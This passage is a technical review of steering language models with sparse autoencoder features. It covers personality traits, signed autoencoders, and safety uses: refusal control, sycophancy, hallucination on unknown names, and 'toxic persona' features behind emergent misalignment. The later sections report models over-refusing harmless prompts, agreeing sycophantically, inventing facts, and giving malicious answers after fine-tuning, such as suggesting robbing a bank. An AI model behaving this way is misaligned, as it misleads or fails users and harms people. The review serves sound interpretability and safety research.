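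For neuroticism, a weaker CAA vector would very likely do better. The sentence the model repeated expresses anxiety, and 93% of the valid answers chose the neurotic option, so the direction looks suitable but applied much too strongly. At a quarter of the strength, CAA might match or beat the feature.

A weaker vector would probably not rescue extraversion. Suppose that the vector has an effect on the score proportional to its strength *c*, plus a general disturbance proportional to *c*². Fitting this to the three measured scores gives

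score = 0.446 + 0.038 c − 0.057 c²

The best positive strength is then about 0.33, and it raises the score by less than 0.01. The true curve may differ, but this suggests that CAA would need another layer or better examples to make this model more extraverted. For conscientiousness, where the two signs have the wrong order, the vector seems to be wrong.

Tuning could also help the SAE method. In the closest work to a replication, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, Courtis and Hu (2026) steered the same model with a different SAE, trained on layer 19. They compared texts written to show high and low levels of each trait, ranked the features by the difference, and combined many of them, adding those for the high pole and subtracting those for the low pole. They then searched for the number of features and the strengths that best balanced the trait against performance on MMLU, a general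 knowledge test.

The best settings varied widely between traits. Extraversion needed 9 features for the high pole and 4 for the low pole, at strengths of 13 and 5 on the paper's scale. Conscientiousness needed 18 and 21 features, both at a strength of 15. Openness needed 25 high-pole features at a strength of 20, and since the search stopped at 25 features, the best number may be higher. For every trait, the combined score rose with strength up to a peak, then dropped steeply as the text lost coherence. A single feature at a single strength therefore suits some traits much better than others, and seems to suit openness least.

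Courtis and Hu then had language models and people say which of two texts, one steered and one not, showed more of the trait. The figures below are the shares of trials in which the judges clearly recognised the steered text:

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

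Openness comes last again, even with 25 features. Courtis and Hu suggest that openness appears in subtler patterns of language, which fits both experiments better than their other explanation, that language models are open by default and so more openness is hard to notice. The unsteered model scored only 0.521 on TRAIT, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. Conscientiousness comes first here, although it hardly moved on TRAIT. A free-form journal entry has no ceiling like the one reached on the questionnaire, and conscientiousness is easy to recognise in a writer who describes spreadsheets with affection.

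This study supports the general claim that SAE features can control personality in this model. It doesn't test whether one feature is enough, and it has no CAA condition.

Another study, *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), does compare SAE vectors with CAA. It uses vectors for all 30 facets of the Big Five to make two models play 26 characters. Each vector combines many SAE features, with weights trained to move low-pole examples towards the high pole. The main measure is the share of characters for whom the model gets all five traits right. The first number in each pair is for general questions about personality, and the second is for questions set in a specific situation.

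| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Faulty answers on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50.0% / 30.7% | 42.3% / 42.3% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| CAA | 73.1% / 76.9% | 76.9% / 84.7% | 29.1% / 25.6% |
| SAE vectors | 76.9% / 76.9% | 73.1% / 80.8% | 7.0% / 3.1% |
| CAA and prompt | 81.0% / 81.0% | 38.5% / 46.2% | 1.8% / 1.4% |
| SAE vectors and prompt | 81.0% / 88.5% | 84.6% / 88.5% | 4.2% / 3.8% |

Each of the 26 characters accounts for 3.8 percentage points, so CAA and the SAE vectors never differ by more than one character when used alone. They differ more clearly in their faulty answers, in which the model repeated itself, fell out of character or wrote extra turns of dialogue. These were common with CAA on Mistral and almost absent with every method on Qwen. This is the second study to find CAA unstable, but here the instability depends on the model. Tang and colleagues got their best results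 by using SAE vectors and a prompt together, whereas Zhang and colleagues treated prompting only as a method to compare against.

*DeSRPA* (2026) trains SAE-based vectors for the same 30 facets in an agent that role-plays in speech. It adjusts personality in layer 15 and speaking style in layer 20, on the view that middle layers handle meaning and deeper ones handle style. *DPN-LE* (2026) uses 1,000 contrast pairs per trait to select ordinary neurons instead of SAE features, and reports competitive control of personality after changing 0.5% of the neurons. If that result holds up, contrasting opposite examples may matter more than using an SAE.

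### Functional faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues also argue that if a feature really represents extraversion, strengthening it should change the model's abilities as well as its answers to a personality test. The model should get better at what extraverts do well and worse at what they do badly. They call this functional faithfulness.

They tested it with part of SocialEval, a benchmark by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in which a main character has to choose what to say, and Chen and colleagues turned these into 2,493 multiple-choice questions. Each question names or describes a social ability and asks which line of dialogue shows it, with wrong answers that look plausible. The questions cover 32 abilities, such as teamwork and detail management. On the English version, people averaged 79% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 57%.

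The next table gives some of the results that Zhang and colleagues report, as the share of correct answers at each steering strength:

| Trait steered | Ability tested | −5 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 0.415 | 0.447 | 0.521 |
| Extraversion | Detail management | 0.574 | 0.500 | 0.412 |
| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 0.629 | 0.465 | 0.357 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 0.446 | 0.571 | 0.618 |
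| Neuroticism | Capacity for trust | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.463 |
| Neuroticism | Capacity for social warmth | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.294 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Agreeableness | Ethical competence | 0.437 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Openness | Creative skill | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Some of the results fit the claim well. More extraversion made the model better at recognising expressive lines and worse at recognising careful attention to detail. More conscientiousness helped with responsibility, and more neuroticism reduced the score for trust.

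Other rows fit badly. Zhang and colleagues say that agreeableness improves anger management and ethical competence, but at +5 both scores are the same as without steering. They changed only when steering made the model less agreeable. Of the ten abilities in the agreeableness table, strengthening the feature lowered seven, left two unchanged and raised one, social warmth, by what looks like a single question. Zhang and colleagues also call creative skill the most notable improvement from openness, but it did not rise. A large rise would have been odd, since the same feature barely changed the model's openness on TRAIT.

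Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. Organisational skill scored 0.545 without steering and 0.455 with more agreeableness, which is consistent with 6 and 5 correct answers out of 11. The two best-known examples are uncertain too. Their scores are consistent with roughly 120 questions for expressive skill and 50 for detail management. Compared with no steering, steering at +5 changed expressive skill by 0.07 and detail management by −0.09, but with that many questions the standard errors of those changes are about 0.06 and 0.10.

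The selection of results makes this worse. Five traits and 32 abilities give 160 combinations, and the paper's tables contain 62 of them, which it describes as characteristic results. In all 62, the score only rises or only falls, sometimes staying level for part of the way. Three scores in random order will rise or fall steadily a third of the time, so we would expect about 53 such combinations out of 160 even if steering had no effect on these abilities.

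Steering probably did have some effect. When Zhang and colleagues steered from less extraversion to more, ethical competence fell by 0.27, which is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be chance even among 160 comparisons. This is the largest fall in that table, but their discussion of extraversion does not explain it.

Some of the changes in the model run opposite to correlations found in people. SocialEval takes its 32 abilities from an inventory in which people rate how well they can do various things, so the model can be compared with human data on the same abilities. Lechner, Knopf and colleagues (2022) tested a German version of the inventory in *The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)*. In their data, extraversion correlates positively with detail management (0.31) and goal regulation (0.46), but both got worse in the model as extraversion increased.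 Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, correlates positively with creative skill and social warmth, but both improved in the model as neuroticism increased.

A study of students provides similar evidence. *Examining SEB skills’ incremental validity over personality traits in predicting academic achievement* reports generally positive correlations between social, emotional and behavioural (SEB) skills and the Big Five traits. The correlations average 0.59 between a skill area and its matching trait, and 0.27 between a skill area and the other traits. These results show little sign of the trade-offs that Zhang and colleagues describe. However, people who think well of themselves may rate themselves highly on everything, which would hide real trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues also cite other research in which extraverts seem less suited to long solitary work. But the literature is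 so varied that it is easy to find support for a pattern after seeing it.

Another problem is that choosing the line that shows detail management tests understanding of the concept, which a disorganised person can have. Human research on extraversion concerns what extraverts tend to do, and gives little reason to expect them to fail to recognise a careful remark. The score could drop because the steered model prefers lively lines whatever the question asks. That would be a real effect of the feature, but closer to a bias in choosing answers than to a loss of ability.

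The evidence for functional faithfulness is therefore suggestive at best. A better test would specify the predicted direction for all 160 combinations in advance, report every result, and include unrelated features steered at the same strength. It would also have the model do tasks that need care or tact, instead of picking out lines that show these qualities.

### Individualism and collectivism

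The pilot on cultural values is an early test of whether the method works beyond personality. Zhang and colleagues report that the search found numerous features that could move the model towards individualism or collectivism. For two of these features, they print the model's answers to a question about whether independence or interdependence matters more.

Without steering, the model answered that independence and interdependence are both crucial but that interdependence is more important. With a feature from layer 22 at a strength of 20, it answered that being independent and self-reliant was "of paramount importance". At −20, it clearly favoured connection with others. A feature from layer 8 had much the same effect at 20, and the model described self-reliance as the foundation of personal growth. At −20, the answer was almost the same as the unsteered one, but without describing independence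 as crucial too.

These strengths are four times those in the main experiment. The printed excerpts are still fluent, but there is no valid rate for how often the outputs were fluent. The question also asks for the model's opinion on the subject of the contrast pairs, so a feature that makes the model speak in favour of self-reliance would pass even if the model's advice to someone deciding whether to move away from an ageing parent didn't change.

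## Why a feature for one pole can push behaviour both ways

Zhang and colleagues steered with five features that all fire mainly on high-pole texts. None is a feature for a low pole such as introversion. Yet subtracting each feature lowered the score for its trait, as if the feature also contained the opposite trait. This is puzzling because an SAE feature's activation is either zero or positive, so it cannot indicate the opposite trait.

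### Why each pole needs its own feature

For each feature, the encoder computes uᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, which can have either sign. ReLU and Top-K then discard the negative values, as does JumpReLU, which keeps only values above a positive threshold. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three rules from a standard method for finding sparse codes, with the extra condition that no activation may be negative, which sparsity itself doesn't require.

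Suppose a model stores sociability along a single line, with outgoing people in direction *d* and reserved people in direction −*d*. An extraversion feature with decoder direction *d* can help rebuild the activations for outgoing people but not for reserved ones, so the SAE needs another feature with decoder direction −*d*. The extraversion feature has zero activation on both a text about a recluse and a text about soup, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

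A contrastive search therefore finds features for both poles, and taking the absolute value of the frequency difference keeps both kinds. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, counted the two kinds for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, using 340 contrast pairs and Gemma 2 2B. Of the features that fired on either side, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative side. We would expect about half even if most of these features had nothing to do with corrigibility, so the count doesn't show how many matter. But some clearly belonged to the negative side. Feature 14004, for example, fired strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones.

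### Reading a feature and writing it

The rule against negative values applies only when the encoder reads the model's activity. Steering bypasses the encoder, and later layers read the altered residual stream with their own weights. If one of those layers reads the stream along a direction *u*, it receives

u · (x + α mᵢ dᵢ) = u · x + α mᵢ (u · dᵢ)

Reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the change. The later layers are nonlinear, but their response to a small enough change is nearly proportional to it. So if adding a little of a feature makes extraverted answers more likely, subtracting a little should make them less likely.

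This explains why the score falls, but it doesn't show that the model has become introverted. Zhang and colleagues treat suppressing one pole as equivalent to enhancing the other. That holds on their questionnaire, because every valid answer counts towards one pole or the other. In free text, a model that stops sounding enthusiastic may sound flat rather than introverted.

Subtracting an extraversion feature could change the output in three ways. It could remove extraversion that was already active, move the model along a two-sided axis towards introversion, or push the activation outside the range that the model normally produces. These explanations predict different observations:

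| Observation | Removal | Move to the opposite | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the feature to zero | Works as well as subtracting more | Has less effect | Has less effect |
| Subtracting where the feature is inactive | No effect | Introverted text | Odd or damaged text |
| Introversion features in later layers | No direct increase | Become more active | No consistent change |
| Random direction of the same length | No similar effect | No similar effect | Similar effect |

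More than one of these can happen at once. At a coefficient of −5, Zhang and colleagues subtracted five times the feature's maximum training activation. Even on a token where the feature is at that maximum, about a fifth of this cancels it, and the rest pushes in the opposite direction. Where the feature is inactive, the whole subtraction pushes that way. Removing the feature might still account for the change in behaviour, since the extra push could have no effect. Setting the feature to zero would have tested this, but they report no such condition.

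Some evidence comes from an attempt to make a version of Gemma 2 2B forget hazardous biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting the relevant features to zero was ineffective, and that the method worked only when it gave them negative values. Setting them to zero may have failed because other features carried the same information. Danilov and colleagues avoided switching features off in their study of personas for the same reason. But this result doesn't show movement towards an opposite, because knowledge of biology has no obvious opposite. The side effects were also at least as large as those of an existing unlearning technique, so some of the forgetting may have been general damage.

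Looking for introversion features that become active is a good test only in later layers. At the layer where the researcher steers, a feature can become active just because of its angle to the steering vector. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, feature 14004 has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 3517, which rarely fires on either kind of prompt. Subtracting 10 units of feature 14004's direction therefore moves the activation about 8 units along feature 3517's direction. Feature 3517 may then become active in the encoder's output, although the vector was only meant to reduce feature 14004.

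Researchers should also run the encoder on the model's full activations, with and without steering, rather than on the steering vector by itself. When Mayne and colleagues ran an encoder on a CAA vector for corrigibility, the strongest feature had an activation of 95. The same feature had an activation of 89 on a vector of zeros, so nearly all of its activation came from the encoder's offsets.

### Whether opposite concepts point in opposite directions

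If happiness and sadness were two ends of one line, their features should have decoder directions with a cosine similarity near −1. An informal experiment tested this on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers searched the automatic labels for 20 pairs of opposite concepts in each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model. Where a concept had several features, they compared every combination. They also compared 20 random pairs.

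On average, the opposites were no more opposed than the random pairs, in either the encoder or the decoder. The measure could detect a relationship where one existed, since the encoder and decoder directions of the same feature had an average similarity of 0.72 in layer 10 and 0.76 in layer 20. Some features did point in almost exactly opposite directions, but their labels were unrelated. In the most opposed pair in layer 10, which had a similarity of −0.99, one label mentioned "Great" in titles and the other mentioned questions about converting measurements.

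This doesn't rule out a two-sided axis. Suppose that happy and sad texts share a component *e*, for emotional content, and differ in a perpendicular component *v*, for mood:

happy = e + v

sad = e − v

cosine similarity = (‖e‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖e‖² + ‖v‖²)

If *e* and *v* have the same length, the similarity is zero, even though the mood components are opposites. Subtracting the happy feature gives −*e* − *v*, which makes the model sadder but also less emotional. Adding the sad feature while subtracting the happy one gives −2*v*, which changes only the mood.

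A small steering test from the same experiment is consistent with this. The researchers steered layer 20 with a happy feature, a sad feature or both, collected 20 answers to "How are you?" for each setting, and had GPT-4o compare them with unsteered answers. Subtracting the happy feature left 15 answers unchanged and made only 2 sadder. Adding the sad feature made 8 sadder, and doing both made 12 sadder. Subtracting the sad feature made 3 answers happier, adding the happy feature made 7 happier, and doing both made 11 happier. With only 20 answers per setting, the benefit of combining the features could be due to chance, but subtraction alone rarely shifted answers towards the opposite mood.

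The geometric result depends on automatic labels, which are often unreliable. They are probably least reliable for the features that do point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They scored each feature *i* by its most opposed partner *j*:

sᵢ = maximum over j of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

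The score is close to 1 when two features point in nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. Most of these frequent features, especially those firing on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The SAE was using two features to represent one line, as expected from the non-negativity argument. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, very few frequent features appeared. The lines therefore seem to be a property of the model rather than an artifact of SAE training.

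The two ends of these lines usually aren't opposites in the ordinary sense. Some lines track the position in a sentence or how uncertain the model is about the next word. Others seem to depend on the text. One pair's features fired on facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one article, and on healthcare and a press conference in another. To steer with such pairs, Sun and colleagues removed both directions from the stream, then added back one end at twice its usual activation in that text. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the completions that changed sides moved in the intended direction. When the judge saw examples from the same text, it couldn't tell which end a completion matched in about 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, that rose to between 53% and 80%. A pair can therefore steer the model in both directions without either end having a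 fixed meaning.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when an ideal SAE with a very small penalty on activity should encode a single quantity with one feature and when it should use two. If the quantity is at one extreme more than half the time, one feature is enough, because the SAE's constant vector can represent that extreme. Otherwise the constant settles at the median, and the SAE needs one feature for values above it and another for values below. An axis with extraverted texts at one end, introverted texts at the other and neutral texts in the middle should therefore get two opposite features.

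The Gemma Scope result suggests that most everyday opposites aren't stored as simply as this. Dorrell's analysis also shows why a shared component would keep the SAE from finding the mood axis. If an activation can be rebuilt from two features, a single feature pointing straight at it can rebuild it with less total activity, which SAE training favours. With *e* and *v* each of length 1, representing a happy text as e + v takes 2 units of activity, while a dedicated happy feature needs only √2, or about 1.41. A large dictionary has room for such features, so it will tend to have one for happy and one for sad instead of one for emotion and one for mood.

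### Autoencoders that allow negative activations

Zhu and colleagues proposed removing the non-negativity condition. Their design, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* values with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one feature can represent both directions along a line. If the encoder computes 3, −5, 1 and 0.5 and *k* is 2, Top-K keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

To illustrate this, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain "man" or "woman", and showed a feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Opposites can therefore share a feature, but the paper doesn't report how many features have a meaningful concept at each end. Removing the condition can't place two concepts on one line if the model stores them in unrelated directions.

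They trained SAEs on four small models and compared AbsTopK with Top-K and JumpReLU on six tasks in eight layers. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. They also steered two of the models to resist harmful requests. Averaged over four layers, the safety score was 75.6 with AbsTopK, 73.8 with Top-K and 75.9 with a difference-in-means vector, which is computed from labelled examples much as a CAA vector is. AbsTopK also preserved slightly more general knowledge than Top-K. But they steered each model in only one direction, so the steering test doesn't show whether the negative side of a feature is useful for steering.

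Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested AbsTopK independently and got mixed results. On the language model Pythia-160M, two training runs produced more similar dictionaries with AbsTopK than with Top-K (average matched similarity of 0.87 versus 0.81). But reconstruction error was higher with AbsTopK (0.177 versus 0.166), whereas Zhu and colleagues had generally found it to be lower. AbsTopK also did worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier, although it had done better at this task in all eight of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflicting reconstruction results.

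They also point out that the removal task switches features off by setting them to zero. Zero means the concept is absent in an ordinary SAE, but in a signed SAE it is a point between two ends, so setting a "man or woman" feature to zero doesn't clearly remove anything. This may put signed SAEs at a disadvantage on such tasks, but it is also a real drawback for someone who wants to switch a concept off.

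A contrastive search on a signed SAE would need to count positive and negative activations separately. Suppose a feature is positive on every extraverted text and negative on every introverted one. If the search counts any non-zero activation as firing, the feature's frequency difference is zero, so the search misses it even though it separates the two sets perfectly.

### Searching and steering at both poles

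With ordinary SAEs, a researcher should keep the sign of the frequency difference and make a separate list of candidates for each pole. The sign also predicts which way each feature will steer behaviour. If a feature steers the opposite way, the researcher should find out why before relying on it.

To make a model introverted, adding an introversion feature may work better than subtracting an extraversion feature. The two can also be combined:

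new activation = old activation + α (mₗ dₗ − mₕ dₕ)

Here *l* is a feature for the low pole and *h* is a feature for the high pole. If both contain the same unwanted component at about the same size, subtracting one from the other cancels it. Courtis and Hu steered with larger combinations of this kind.

Whichever vector a researcher uses, both signs need testing, because the effects can differ greatly in size. If S(α) is the trait score at strength α, we can split the result into two parts:

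part that reverses with the sign = (S(α) − S(−α)) / 2

part that does not = (S(α) + S(−α)) / 2 − S(0)

Zhang and colleagues' extraversion feature raised the score by 0.21 when pushed one way and lowered it by 0.05 when pushed the other. Most of the effect, 0.13, depends on the direction of the push, but the other 0.08 raises the score either way. That 0.08 could come from disturbing the model at all or from a limit on how far the score can fall. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to tell which.

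The scoring also has to distinguish introversion from a lack of extraversion. A judge could give each answer two ratings, one for signs of extraversion, such as seeking company, and one for signs of introversion, such as seeking solitude. If subtracting the feature lowers the extraversion rating but leaves the introversion rating unchanged, the model has become less extraverted without becoming more introverted.

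## The same search applied to refusal, hallucination and misaligned personas

For behaviours that matter for safety, researchers have contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, names a model can give correct facts about with names it can't, and a model with an altered copy of itself. They chose these contrasts because there is no ready-made description of two opposite poles for these behaviours, as there is in psychology for the Big Five traits.

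### Refusing the right requests

A model can get refusal wrong by helping with a harmful request or by turning down a harmless one. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, looked for features that would make Llama-3 8B refuse more harmful requests without making it less useful. They searched 65,536 features, all from the 25th layer.

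Their positive set was 100 harmful prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that follows government and company policies. The negative set was 100 everyday prompts written by another language model. They treat these as pairs, but the two prompts in a pair come from unrelated datasets and needn't share a subject, length or style. A feature for crime as a topic would separate the sets as well as a feature for harmful intent. The score combines the size of the difference with its consistency:

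score = |D| / D_max + 0.5 × (1 − V)

Here D is a feature's normalised difference in activation between the two sets, D_max is the largest D of any feature, and V is the variance across pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The maximum score is 1.5, so the researchers can't have used the paper's stated cut-off of 1.7.

They report steering results for three features, with scores scaled so that the unsteered model gets 100 on both AIR-Bench, a safety test, and AlpacaEval, a test of general usefulness. Steering with two of the features raised safety but lowered usefulness. Adding feature 9000, which fires more on harmless prompts, gave 108.8 for safety and 83.7 for usefulness. Subtracting feature 43692 gave 107.2 and 92.4, and doing so at twice the strength gave 109.8 and 74.1.

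The top-scoring feature, 35831, seemed to avoid the trade-off. Subtracting it raised safety to 118.9 at a strength of 2 and usefulness to 111.1 at a strength of 4, so the headline claim of 18.9% more safety and 11.1% more usefulness combines results from two settings. The increase in safety is also surprising because the feature fires mainly on harmful prompts. If the model used it to recognise them, subtracting it should have led to fewer refusals. Bhargav and Zhu chose a control feature that responds equally to both kinds of prompt but report no results for it, so the gain could partly be a general effect of steering.

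AlpacaEval is also a poor test of whether refusals are accurate, because few of its prompts look harmful. XSTest is better because it includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest before any steering, but also 21.6% of the safe ones. Clamping a refusal feature to higher values made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds, without making it better at telling them apart, and lowered its scores on general benchmarks. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* instead uses SAE features to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

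### Sycophancy

A forum study, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, reverses the usual order. The researchers started with a finished steering vector for Phi-3 Mini and then looked for the SAE features inside it. For sycophancy, the positive set was multiple-choice answers that agree with the user's stated opinion, and the negative set was answers that don't. The average difference in activations at layer 20 gives a CAA vector *v*. An algorithm called gradient pursuit then finds a few features whose weighted sum comes close to it:

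v ≈ c₁ d₁ + c₂ d₂ + c₃ d₃

A feature's score is thus its contribution to rebuilding the vector.

The researchers had already tried this on a refusal vector. They rebuilt it from just two features, and removing the rebuilt direction from the model affected refusals at least as much as removing the original. They then subtracted the average SAE activations on harmless texts from those on harmful texts, and the same two features had the largest differences. For refusal, contrasting the features directly therefore found the same features as decomposing the dense vector, although the test used only 100 prompts.

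For sycophancy, the search found three features with no obvious connection to flattery. One fires on answers, including some wrong ones, another on repeated phrases, and the third just after a multiple-choice answer. The test question came from a user who thinks everyone should eat candy for every meal. The unsteered model disagreed. When steered with the CAA vector, it answered yes in garbled English, and when steered with the three features, it first agreed and then explained why the idea was bad. The researchers print examples but report no success rate. In two Gemma models, they found no small set of features that reproduced the vector's effect.

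The choice of contrast may partly explain this result. An answer that agrees with the user also repeats something the user has said, so a feature for repetition could separate the two sets. The repeated-phrase feature also picked out correct answers on MMLU with 56.1% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so it doesn't seem to represent truth in general either.

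### Names the model knows and names it doesn't

Language models often hallucinate, or make things up, when asked about a person or work they know nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and used the answers to label each name. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

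Their score starts from the frequency difference between unknown and known names, measured on the last token of the name. They calculated it separately for each type of name and kept the lowest of the four values:

score = minimum of the frequency differences for players, films, cities and songs

Reversing the subtraction finds features for known names. If one feature scores 0.9 on players, cities and songs but 0.1 on films, and another scores 0.5 on all four, the first has the higher average (0.7) but the second has the higher minimum. Ranking features by their minimum score is useful for any behaviour that should show across many situations. In the Big Five search, taking the minimum over a trait's six facets would have removed features that track only one of them.

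Ferrando and colleagues also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. They chose one feature for known names and one for unknown names from across all layers. To check the features further, they ran the model on the titles of 283 songs released after its training data ended. The unknown-name features fired more often on these, as expected.

For the causal test, they asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined to answer. It declined some without any intervention, and adding the unknown-name feature raised the rate to nearly 100% for all four types of name, well above the average for ten random features. Editing the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced the rate. Adding the known-name feature reduced it only slightly, though in one example from the paper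 it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steering was very strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, but they applied it only to the last token of the name and the markers that end the user's prompt.

This study goes further than most in showing how its feature works. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers collect facts from the name and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to known names, so fewer facts would reach the end of the prompt. It is unclear whether the feature tracks knowledge or only familiarity. Testing famous names that the model recognises but knows little about would help to separate the two, but the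 researchers probably dropped many such names.

Contrasting right and wrong answers gave a weaker signal. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features whose average activation differed most between right and wrong answers, relative to the variation within each group. The best one predicted errors with an ROC-AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. It activates on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They used it only for prediction, not steering.

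### One model before and after fine-tuning

Further training on a narrow set of examples, called fine-tuning, can have broad side effects. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To study this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared interpretability with steering) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They reported the results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, one of the resulting models suggested robbing a bank.

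Here the positive set is the fine-tuned model and the negative set is the original, and both read the same texts. The SAE came from a middle layer of the base model and had 2.1 million features. The search narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much this average rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
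3. Steer the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, use the highest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 10 strongest features.

Since the texts are identical, differences in wording cannot explain the result. However, fine-tuning may change a model's tone or format as well as its values, which would also raise the activation of features for tone and format. The final ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by the rise in their activation, so testing only the top nine would have missed them all.

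The strongest of the ten was the 10th-ranked feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona. In web text it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Six of the others relate to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but not from the one trained on bad legal advice.

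Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. They added its direction to the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost every good-advice one. Becoming more like the toxic character is thus an easy way for the model to fit the bad advice, but the model also takes on the character's other traits. The feature could also serve as a warning sign, because its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

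A search for features whose activation rises will miss those whose activation falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop activates on clear explanatory writing and at the start of the assistant's replies. Adding it back reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But subtracting such features from the original model did little to make it malicious.

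Nadaf extracted his persona directions from the original model, before any misaligned version existed, and compared their effects with those of random directions. This avoids the objection that such features merely describe a model that has already gone wrong.

### Persona features in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The replication uses a different score. It subtracts the original model's average activation at the last token before the answer from the fine-tuned model's, then computes the cosine similarity between the difference and each of 131,072 decoder directions. It then runs a quick steering test on the top 200 features in each layer, using 32 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned.

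The study presents ten features from one layer of each model, which people judged relevant with the help of automatic labels and the steering scores. They include an "evil persona" in Llama and sarcasm and cruelty in Qwen. Switching off all ten reduced misalignment substantially but not to zero, partly because fine-tuning did much else besides strengthening these features. The highest similarity in Llama was 0.134, so that feature's direction accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the change (0.134² ≈ 0.018).

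In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to four open models. They improved the contrast by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to learning about medicine or law should cancel out. They again scored each feature by the difference in its average activation. They took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, read their descriptions, and selected about 30 candidates per model.

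Of these candidates, 20% caused misalignment when added, close to the 19% of personality candidates that the psychologists accepted. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned with no more than 10% incoherent, whereas fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned. In Llama, three of the four features that caused misalignment had also appeared in the earlier replication, even though the two studies scored features differently.

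The controls in this study are unusually informative. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. The table shows the average misalignment rate at each feature's best strength:

| Model | Selected features | Random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

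Both groups could be tested at their best strength, so the choice of strength doesn't explain the gap. Most of the selected features had little effect, which lowered their averages. But a random feature from the list had almost no effect, and the size of a feature's rise in activation did not predict how well it steered. The contrast shortened the list, and much of the remaining narrowing came from reading the feature descriptions.

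### Contrasting a model's own good and bad answers

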